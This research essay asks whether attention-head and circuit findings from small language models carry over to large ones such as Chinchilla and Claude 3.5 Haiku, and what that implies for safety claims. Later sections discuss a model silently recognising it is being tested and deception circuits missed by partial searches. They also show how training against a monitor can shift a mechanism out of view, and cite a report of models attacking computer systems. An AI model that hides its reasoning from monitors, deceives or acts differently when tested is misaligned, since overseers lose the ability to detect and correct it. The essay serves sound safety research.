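Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested whether methods developed on models the size of GPT-2 would work on Chinchilla, a decoder with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads. They chose multiple-choice questions, because smaller versions of Chinchilla couldn't answer these by letter:

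| Parameters | Correct when scored by letter, % | Correct when scored by answer text, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25 | 27 |
| 7 billion | 26 | 32 |
| 70 billion | 68 | 65 |

Random guessing scores 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model contained the knowledge to answer some of the questions but couldn't give the answers as letters, so researchers couldn't have found this circuit by studying that model.

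Lieberum and colleagues left aside how Chinchilla works out the answer and asked how it gets from the answer to the letter. Every component adds its output $f$ to the residual stream, so they could calculate how much each one directly raises the score of the correct letter $y$ compared with the average of the four letters:

$$\Delta(f)=\frac{1}{r}\Bigl(u_y-\frac{u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D}{4}\Bigr)^{\!\top} f$$

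Here $u_y$ is the direction that makes the model output $y$, and $r$ accounts for the final normalisation. Of 5,200 components, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward parts supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When Lieberum and colleagues copied the outputs of these 45 components from a run in which a different letter was correct, the model mostly switched to that letter.

The standard methods worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched on their own. Later layers may have compensated, but Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation.

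The most interesting heads, called "correct letter" heads, attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it. In "(B) 1945", the letter comes before the answer text, so the causal mask prevents the vector at "B" from containing any information about "1945". An earlier head, in layer 24, attends to the text of the correct answer and brings information about it to the last token. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries to find the matching letter.

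Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out what these queries and keys mean. They could compress each query and key to three numbers without harming the heads' performance on ordinary questions. In this three-dimensional space, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The corners may stand for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on.

To test this, they altered the prompts. Changing the punctuation had no significant effect. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters (O, E, B and P, for example), patching the compressed queries and keys recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task overall, and the correct letter heads didn't seem to contribute at all.

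The queries and keys for unfamiliar labels still pointed in roughly the right directions, but they were shorter. An invented example shows why that matters. Put the four keys at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and let the query be 1.5 times the correct key. Leaving aside the division by $\sqrt{d}$, shortening both the queries and the keys has this effect:

| Length of queries and keys | Score of the correct label | Score of each other label | Attention to the correct label |
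|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.5 | −1.5 | 99% |
| Half | 1.13 | −0.38 | 60% |
| A quarter | 0.28 | −0.09 | 33% |

A head can therefore represent the right general idea and still fail on unusual inputs. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads respond partly to a label's place in the list and partly to the specific letters. McGee and Blank similarly found that syntax heads became less reliable when a sentence's content was strange. In both cases, finding the heads was easier than describing what they respond to.

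### Replacing the feed-forward parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Chinchilla study treated each head and each feed-forward part as one unit. A unit that large can do many unrelated jobs, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, broke the feed-forward parts into smaller pieces. They developed the method on an 18-layer model and also applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku is from Anthropic's smallest line of models, though they call it a frontier model, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed its size.

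Their tool is a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the feed-forward parts. It consists of features, units that are zero most of the time and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can add to the output in that layer and every later one. The imitation of layer $\ell$'s feed-forward output is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

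where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features in layer $\ell'$, and $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ is what they write to layer $\ell$. Training reduces the difference between $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ and the real output and penalises active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Typically, only about a hundred features are active at any one token.

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the original model's feed-forward parts. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easier prompts would have given a higher figure.

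To study a single prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back in so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The replacement can produce the same outputs and still work differently, so they also change features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

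The arrows only add up if every contribution is proportional to its source, so Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention weights at their values for that prompt. Suppose a head attends to a token with a weight of 0.8, a feature at that token has an activation of 2, and each unit that arrives adds 0.5 to a later feature. The contribution is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5, or 0.8. Doubling the activation doubles the contribution only if the weight stays at 0.8. In the real model, doubling the activation would also change the token's key, which would change the weight.

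The graphs therefore show which information moved between tokens but not why a head attended where it did. This is a serious gap for research on syntax heads, positional heads and induction heads, because researchers define them by where they attend. The omission can also make a word look less important than it is. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows hardly any influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects the attention weights.

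In the companion paper on Haiku, the team reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason for the failures was that the graphs left out attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts.

### Why a head attends to a token

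Kamath and colleagues filled part of this gap by splitting the attention score itself into features. If the vector of the attending token is a sum of features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the vector of the attended token is a sum of features $g_n$ with activations $b_n$, then

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j=\sum_{m,n}a_m\,b_n\;f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,g_n$$

apart from a constant and the part of each vector that the features miss. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score, so a researcher can list the pairs by size and read off what the head is matching.

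Kamath and colleagues tried the new method on "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The original graph showed only that the model attended to "Sally" and copied it. The new method showed that the heads responsible selected for two features, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the second feature in the keys of 3% to 10% of the heads, Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead.

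They needed fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention of the others, apparently because heads in later layers otherwise compensated by attending to "Sally". Ordinary ablations could therefore badly underestimate the role of induction heads in Haiku.

The first half of the circuit was also less mechanical than in the textbook version. The heads that passed "Aunt" on to "Sally" matched a first name to a title before it, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues call them previous-token heads because of what they do in this prompt. But the analysis left out position, so it isn't clear whether the heads would count as positional by Voita and colleagues' standard.

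Haiku and Chinchilla can also be compared on how they answer multiple-choice questions. In Haiku, the heads that copy the letter attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question. Moving this feature from one option to another changed the answer. Lieberum and colleagues looked for a general signal of this kind in the scores of Chinchilla's correct letter heads but didn't find one, and those heads needed information about which letter to attend to.

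The two models may solve the same task differently. Alternatively, Haiku's heads may correspond to Chinchilla's earlier head in layer 24, which also attends to the correct answer, and the two studies may have described different stages of a similar circuit. Nobody has run the same experiment on both models, which come from different companies, and outsiders can't run it either.

The method explains attention scores, but the attention weight on a token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to a word because the word matches its query, or because every other token, including the first, scores low. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that keep a head from attending elsewhere, so the method is less suited to explaining why a head is inactive than why it is active.

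### Haiku's heads on ordinary text

A head that does one thing in a chosen prompt may do something else in other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool to check this and used it to examine several of Haiku's heads on a broad collection of text.

Induction heads appeared in all parts of the network. Those in early layers mostly copied exact tokens, while those in middle layers matched more loosely, for instance across languages or between "aunt" and "uncle". One head matched rhyming words. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream" because its query and key matched on the "ee" sound. It then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

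This is good evidence that Olsson and colleagues were right to expect looser forms of induction in large models. It doesn't show how much these heads contribute to learning from examples, because Luger and colleagues did not ablate them. A low induction score doesn't rule out this kind of head, because the score counts only identical tokens.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes another head, found while studying how Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in activation space, and attention heads transform this curve. At each line break, this head attends to the previous line break, which helps the model work out the line's width.

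On a wider range of text, Luger and colleagues found that the same head also links the pieces of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret", and the two parts of a year, such as "776" to "1". In their test, it linked the parts of a year strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they couldn't have guessed from the attention maps. Calling it a "line width head" would be misleading, because that name describes only one task and leaves out most of what the head does.

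The multiple-choice head seems to have a single function that is broader than its name implies. None of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It appears to find whatever the model has marked as relevant and is about to output, including in dialogues and sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues think these are all one behaviour but can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

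Their last example shows a more general problem with reading attention maps. One head seemed to attend from a country to places that don't belong there. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the cities was elsewhere. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the others. But on real text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87.

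The text was about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the vector at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the later head's attention weight on "a" fell to 0.08. The later head was responding to a country that wasn't visible in the token itself.

Nearly all the scores for syntax heads and induction heads are based on the assumption that the token at a position identifies the information held there. In a deep model, these scores will miss some heads and misdescribe others, and the Ivory Coast example doesn't show how many.

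### The cost of a replacement, and experts that change

Barez and colleagues list scalability among the field's open problems. Cross-layer transcoders are hard to scale because each feature needs one vector to read from the residual stream and one for every layer it writes to. In a model with $L$ layers and equally many features in each, this averages $1+(L+1)/2$ vectors per feature.

In a model with 92 layers, such as Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, each feature would need 47.5 vectors on average. If each vector had 8,000 numbers (an assumed width), 30 million features would require 11.4 trillion parameters, almost five times as many as the model itself. Even more features might be needed, since 30 million was the number for the much smaller Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that training a transcoder takes considerable cost and effort, although it can then be used on any number of prompts. A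 separate transcoder for each layer would need only two vectors per feature, or 480 billion parameters here, but in their tests per-layer transcoders matched the original model less well.

The replacement might not be necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that the field misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. If so, much of the cost would disappear. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. It concerns neurons, so it would not explain what the attention heads do.

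Mixture-of-experts models create a different problem, which affects even simple patching. The router's choice of experts depends on the token's vector, so changing the output of an earlier head may also change which experts run. Here is an invented layer that runs the two experts with the highest router scores:

| | Router score before the patch | Router score after | Effect on the answer's score when active |
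|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| Expert 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| Expert 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The patch makes the router choose Expert 3 instead of Expert 2, which lowers the answer's score by 1.0. If the patched head's own output lowers it by another 0.1, the experimenter measures an effect of 1.1 and may conclude that the head is very important. On a similar prompt where Expert 2 had a slightly larger lead, the router would still choose Expert 2, and the measured effect would be 0.1.

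Both numbers are correct, since changing experts is a real consequence of changing the head, but an average over prompts would describe neither case well. The experimenter could hold the choice of experts fixed, as Ameisen and colleagues did with attention weights, but the experiment would then not explain why those experts ran. In a deep model, a different choice of experts in one layer can also change the choices in all later layers.

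### From complete explanations to monitors

The largest interpretability teams have meanwhile become less interested in complete explanations. Smith et al., in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's team had moved by December 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that directly solves safety problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. It now gives priority to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

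One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Another is that developers increasingly need to look inside their models. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, such as when they attacked real computer systems.

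Lindsey considers translating a model's internal activity into text a more tractable approach. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one tool of this type. The tool uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a vector from the residual stream into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the vector. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with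 other methods.

They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it, and found cases where the model had recognised that it was in a test without saying so. Opus is a larger class of model than Haiku, so this evidence comes from a larger model than the studies of individual heads described here. But like a probe on a whole layer, a description can show that the model has recognised a test without showing which heads, if any, carried that information.

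## What the record implies for safety claims drawn from small models

Safety researchers study small models largely because they can open them up, and they hope that the results also apply to models that could do serious harm. Whether they do depends on what a claim needs to be true of the larger model:

| Kind of claim | What must be true of the large model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It contains the mechanism | Copying ability appears abruptly during training |
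| Monitoring | Someone can find the mechanism, and watching it gives a reliable signal | A few heads show when the model is recalling a fact |
| Intervention | Changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, without too much other damage | Removing certain heads stops the model from imitating bad examples |
| Absence | It contains no mechanism of a harmful kind | The model has no circuit for deception |

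Existence claims ask the least of the evidence. Absence claims ask the most, because a single overlooked mechanism makes them false.

### Which mechanisms should exist in other models

Trott suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur if its function is closely tied to token sequences and to the training objective of predicting the next token, and if researchers did not define it in advance by an abstract human concept. It also helps if the mechanism can extend from exact cases to abstract ones, because it could then explain more of what a model does. For example, an induction head may match similar words as well as identical ones.

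The four findings from small models fit these criteria to different degrees:

| Finding | What defines it | Does it help to predict the next token? | Evidence from larger decoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax heads | A human category (a grammatical relation) | Indirectly | Present up to 8 billion parameters, with an uncertain causal role |
| Previous-token heads | Token positions | Yes | Present up to 70 billion parameters, and removing them does severe damage |
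| Induction heads | Repeated tokens | Yes | Widespread, but with little effect on most few-shot tasks above 1 billion parameters |
| Attention sinks | Usually the first position | Not directly | Present up to 405 billion parameters, but weak in models with gates |

The criteria correctly favour previous-token heads over syntax heads. They also favour induction heads, but this is not independent evidence for the criteria, because Trott derived them from the success of induction heads. Induction heads recur in larger models but are much less important there for learning from examples, so meeting both criteria does not guarantee that a mechanism will matter as much in a larger model.

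The criteria fail most clearly on attention sinks. Attending to an uninformative first token has no obvious benefit for prediction, so the criteria would rank sinks low, yet sinks are among the most widespread patterns in language models. They seem to result from the design of softmax attention, so a useful third criterion would be whether a model's design favours the mechanism. Trott similarly calls for research that links the design properties of models to the mechanisms they develop.

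The first criterion is a problem for safety research because deception, power-seeking and awareness of being tested are all human categories. Mechanisms for them are therefore among those we should least expect to recur in the same form.

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads matter for safety because their abrupt formation illustrates how an undesired behaviour could also emerge abruptly, giving people little time to prepare. The argument requires only that sudden changes be possible in large models, and induction heads formed abruptly in every model the team trained with more than one layer. But function vector heads, which matter more for learning from examples, strengthened gradually in the Pythia models. The abrupt formation of induction heads is therefore a poor guide to how suddenly another ability would appear.

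### Whether a known mechanism can be watched

Venkatesh claims that circuits in models with grouped-query attention are stable across inputs, so a monitoring tool built on them would behave consistently. The evidence comes from Qwen2.5, where the heads most important for factual recall were the same whether a model was tested on all the facts it knew or only on the easier facts that every model in its family knew. In the two larger Pythia models, the most important heads differed between the two sets of facts.

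However, the easier facts are a subset of the facts each model knew, and the overlap differs greatly between the two families:

| Model | Facts the model knows | Facts its family shares | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 91 | 84 | 92% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 265 | 84 | 32% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 357 | 84 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 267 | 230 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 299 | 230 | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 330 | 230 | 70% |

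The two tests for Qwen2.5 shared most of their questions, so the circuit had little opportunity to change. Pythia 160M, the one Pythia model with a similar overlap, also needed the same number of ablations on both sets. The apparent stability could therefore come from the choice of facts rather than from grouped-query attention.

Even a stable circuit may be useless for monitoring. A monitor has to track something that differs between safe and unsafe behaviour, but a first-layer head that is essential to almost everything the model does is likely to be active almost all the time. Venkatesh did not test any circuit for a safety-relevant behaviour and leaves open whether the pattern would hold for one.

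A model can also perform a known function through an unmonitored attention pattern. In a side experiment, Şahin and colleagues penalized the attention pattern of induction heads during training. At two penalty strengths, induction scores fell but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. One model learned to read the information it needed from positions next to those where an induction head would attend. A monitor based on the usual induction score would have missed this mechanism.

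The penalty put direct pressure on the pattern. Monitoring alone does not, but a developer creates similar pressure by training against a monitor's warnings or discarding every model version that triggers them.

### Removing induction heads to block bad examples

Some models pick up bad behaviour from examples in their prompts, which a developer may want to prevent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of risky financial advice, either as example answers from an assistant or as documents to consult, then asked it about other subjects. On 35 questions unrelated to money or danger, 28.6% of the model's answers were misaligned after the example answers and 1.1% after the documents. Several other models showed no such gap.

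The developer starts with a 70-million-parameter model, in which induction heads and function vector heads matter about equally for few-shot accuracy. Removing the induction heads makes the model worse at learning from any examples, including bad ones. The developer concludes that removing induction heads will also protect larger models from bad examples.

The claim that few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads fails above 1 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt showed that removing induction heads from models of that size lowers few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, provided the top function vector heads stay in place.

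Olsson and colleagues asked where the mechanism could change between small and large models, and why none of their measurements showed a change. One answer is that their main measurement, the token-loss difference, was poorly suited to detecting one. It was about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, but larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, too early for this measure to detect. Olsson and colleagues did warn that extrapolating over such a range of sizes needs caution.

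The behaviour in Gemini doesn't look like copying either. A model can't copy its answer to a question about philosophy from advice about investments. The documents also contained the same harmful advice as the examples, so a head that only copies text would have had the same text to copy in both cases. The rate of misaligned answers depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to continue in the same way, the rate after the documents rose from 0% to 68%. They did not examine attention heads, so we don't know which ones are involved.

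A narrower version of the developer's claim has better support. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave decoders up to 40 worked examples with consistently wrong labels. In one invented task, for instance, the examples labelled vegetables as "sport". The researchers looked for heads that, at "beet", attend to the labels of earlier vegetables:

$$\text{score}(h)=S_h-\frac{D_h}{m-1}$$

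Here $S_h$ is the head's total attention to labels of items from the same class, $D_h$ is its attention to the labels of all other items, and $m$ is the number of labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.5.

Halawi and colleagues zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Across 14 classification datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9%, with a small loss of accuracy on correct examples. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. When only half the labels were wrong, zeroing the selected heads reduced the gap by about 15%.

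These five heads match items by class and sit in late layers, so the standard test on repeated random tokens might not find them. Some could also be function vector heads, which researchers had not yet described. Halawi and colleagues found the heads in the same model they wanted to change, using a test for the behaviour they wanted to reduce. Their result supports looking for the responsible heads in each model, but gives little support to removing whatever heads mattered in a smaller one.

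Another of their experiments shows how badly an intervention can carry over. They removed all attention heads from the later layers of three models:

| Model | Parameters, billions | Accuracy gap, intact model, points | Gap without late attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 28.1 | 16.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 16.5 | 16.4 |

Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have expected it to work in GPT-NeoX, where it had almost no effect. Three models are too few to tell whether size is the reason.

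Whether the intervention works also depends on the kind of imitation. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing more than three induction heads effectively stopped Llama 3.1 8B from detecting patterns in its prompt. On tasks where the pattern was a repeated meaning, the model could compensate for losing some of the heads. The developer's method might therefore stop a model from repeating an insult word for word but not from adopting a hostile attitude.

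Removing heads has drawbacks too. Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing the heads that copy false answers could damage useful skills, because the related heads they studied also help with ciphers and arithmetic in base 8. The heads may also form again if training continues. When Şahin and colleagues reset the weights of induction heads partway through training, the model formed more induction heads than it would have otherwise.

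### A defence that depends on attention sinks

Some safety methods already use findings about attention heads. One example, *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), is designed to protect models from harmful fine-tuning. Many companies let customers train a model further on their own data, and even a small share of harmful examples can make it stop refusing dangerous requests.

Their method finds the token that receives the most attention in a text and measures each head's average attention to it. They compare this "sink value" $\alpha_h$ on harmful answers with its value on refusals of the same requests:

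$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful})-\alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

During fine-tuning, they add a penalty on every head for which this difference, the sink divergence, is positive:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h}\max(0,\,d_h)$$

Here $H$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model had only two heads, with divergences of 0.04 and −0.02, the average would be 0.02, and the default $\lambda$ of 300 would add 6 to the loss.

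They fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples each, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were mathematics problems. The table gives the share of unsafe answers to new harmful requests:

| Model | No defence, % | Best rival defence, % | Surgery, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.6 | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.3 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.3 | 17.2 | 11.3 |

Accuracy on the mathematics problems improved or stayed within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning, although some other defences kept Gemma's accuracy higher. This is decent evidence that the penalty works in these models.

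The explanation is less convincing. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that heads with positive divergence cause harmful behaviour. But if a sink lets a head do nothing, a head with positive divergence is *less* active on harmful answers than on refusals, so it is not obvious why it would cause the harmful answers. Their account of the supporting experiment is also inconsistent. They write in the caption and the conclusion that disabling these heads makes the model less harmful, but in one sentence of the text they write that it makes the model more harmful.

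They say the method works across models because attention sinks are "ubiquitous". That was a fair description of most decoders in 2024, but gates in the attention layers can nearly remove the sink. The calculation would still run in a gated model, because some token always receives the most attention, but the penalty could be much weaker. Qiu and colleagues measured about a tenfold reduction in the sink. If a gate cut a head's sink values by that much, from 0.60 and 0.55 to 0.060 and 0.055, the head's divergence would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the penalty would shrink by the same factor.

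A larger $\lambda$ could fix that. The harder problem is that a gate can shut off a head's output no matter which tokens the head attends to. Training could then satisfy the penalty by changing where heads with closed gates attend, which would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. OpenAI's gpt-oss models pose a different problem. Their built-in substitute for a sink is not a token, so a search for the most-attended token would miss it.

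A version of *Surgery* for gated models could compare gate values on harmful answers and refusals, but it would need testing. Until then, the evidence supports *Surgery* as a defence for models with ordinary attention sinks and 8 to 14 billion parameters.

### Claims that a mechanism is absent

Olsson and colleagues also discussed mesa-optimisation, a hypothetical process in which a model develops its own optimisation process, possibly with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Some researchers worry that in-context learning could work this way, but Olsson and colleagues "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers".

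The study's report of seeing no mesa-optimisers is accurate about what was observed, but it offers very little reassurance about large models. The study measured attention patterns, prediction errors and the effects of removing single heads, and it's unclear what a mesa-optimiser would look like in such data. The study also didn't identify function vector heads. Some components appeared only in its larger models. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attended to the token that an induction head would copy but made that token less likely, and a search of the small models would have missed these heads.

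Barez and colleagues say that false confidence is perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research. In one of their hypothetical examples, researchers examine 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. In another, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour and overlooks a feature that contributes to deception but has a harmless description.

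Simple arithmetic shows how little such a search should change anyone's mind. Suppose we initially give a 10% probability to a deception circuit in a large model. Suppose also that a search detects the circuit whenever it examines the right part, and never raises a false alarm. If $c$ is the share of the model examined and $s$ is the probability that the examined model would share the circuit, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

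$$P=\frac{0.1\,(1-cs)}{0.1\,(1-cs)+0.9}$$

| Search that finds nothing | $c$ | $s$ | Remaining probability, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the large model | 0.3 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 30% of a small model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| All of a small model | 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| All of a small model that lacks the ability in question | 1 | 0 | 10 |

A complete search of a small model can be worth more than a partial search of a large one, but only if the small model is reasonably likely to share the circuit. The last row may be the relevant one for safety, because a model too weak to deceive anyone probably has no working circuit for deception, just as the smaller versions of Chinchilla had none for choosing the right letter.

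These numbers are also optimistic, because real searches miss things even in the parts they examine. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small model with several induction heads in its second layer. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest of these heads switched on, and it was still about 98% when only that head was switched off. An experimenter who tested the strongest head only by removing it would have concluded that it did nothing.

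Redundancy also weakens claims to have removed a harmful mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a deception circuit is reported to be completely gone, even though a backup pathway has emerged after the removal.

Replacement models, such as the transcoders that researchers used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, raise a related concern. If a replacement model contains no deception circuit, the original may still have one. The concern applies even more strongly to a small language model that stands in for a large one, because researchers at least train a transcoder to imitate the model they want to understand.

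### The case for small models

Research on small models is still useful because much of it produces methods, and a method can transfer even if the original finding doesn't. Patching worked on Chinchilla, although the circuit it found there was new. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applied one search procedure to several versions of Qwen2.5-3B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice, and selected five heads in each version. Restoring those heads to their behaviour before fine-tuning reduced misalignment more than restoring matched random heads did. The claim that this procedure works on new models doesn't depend on all of them using the same heads.

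Monitors can avoid the problem in a similar way, because a developer can train a new probe on the target model if there are labelled examples of the behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite work on models trained to deceive, in which the deception was detectable from internal activations even though it could escape ordinary tests. But the researchers knew which answers were deceptive because they had planted the behaviour. For deception that arises by itself, collecting reliable labels may be the hardest part. Probes can also become less accurate on inputs that differ from their training data.

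Small models are also where researchers can best check whether their methods give the right answer. Barez and colleagues propose toy models with known mechanisms as benchmarks. Olsson and colleagues' paper includes a good example of such checking, a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research. In decoders with two attention layers, Scherlis replaced the attention of each head in the induction circuit with the pattern that the textbook description predicts. Zero per cent would mean that the replacement was as bad as removing the head, and 100% that it was as good as the original:

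| Replacement | Performance recovered, % |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends exactly to the previous token | 99 |
| Induction head attends to the first token and to exact single-token matches | about 65 |
| The same, with matches of two tokens in a row included | about 75 |

In these models, the usual description of a previous-token head is almost complete, but that of an induction head leaves out about a quarter to a third of what the head's attention contributes. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model.

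An explanation can be wrong even for a toy model. Barez and colleagues describe a series of papers on networks that learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One paper proposed an algorithm, a second argued that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. If careful researchers can disagree about networks this simple, a first explanation of a circuit in a large language model deserves some doubt.

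Developers might also make large models easier to interpret. Venkatesh suggests that the field consider which design choices to encourage, and Barez and colleagues review ways to train models with sparser weights or attention. I would not count on grouped-query attention for this, because the evidence for it has problems, but the general idea is reasonable. To test it, researchers would have to train matched models with and without a given design and compare how well they can predict the effects of interventions on each.

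### What a safety claim should report

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and with which tools, and phrase their conclusions accordingly. Claims that extend to other models need more detail. Here is what a full report could contain, with Halawi and colleagues' intervention as the example:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Intervention: removing some heads reduces imitation of wrong examples |
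| Model and type of attention | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters, softmax attention in every layer |
| How the researchers chose the heads | Highest scores on one invented labelling task |
| Measure of behaviour | Accuracy gap between correct and consistently wrong examples, on 14 datasets |
| Size of the effect | Gap 38.9% smaller on average, or about 15% when half of the labels were wrong |
| Control | Five random heads, which barely helped |
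| Side effects | Small loss of accuracy with correct examples |
| Unexplained remainder | About 60% of the gap |
| Known alternative explanation | Some of the five may be function vector heads |
| What would require a new test | A different model, another kind of attention, or further training |

To support a claim about larger models, researchers should also repeat the measurement at several sizes and show the trend. The developer in the hypothetical would have discovered the mistake by testing freely available models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Outsiders can't make the final measurement on a closed model, so they should present their claim as a prediction and say which result from the developer would prove it wrong.
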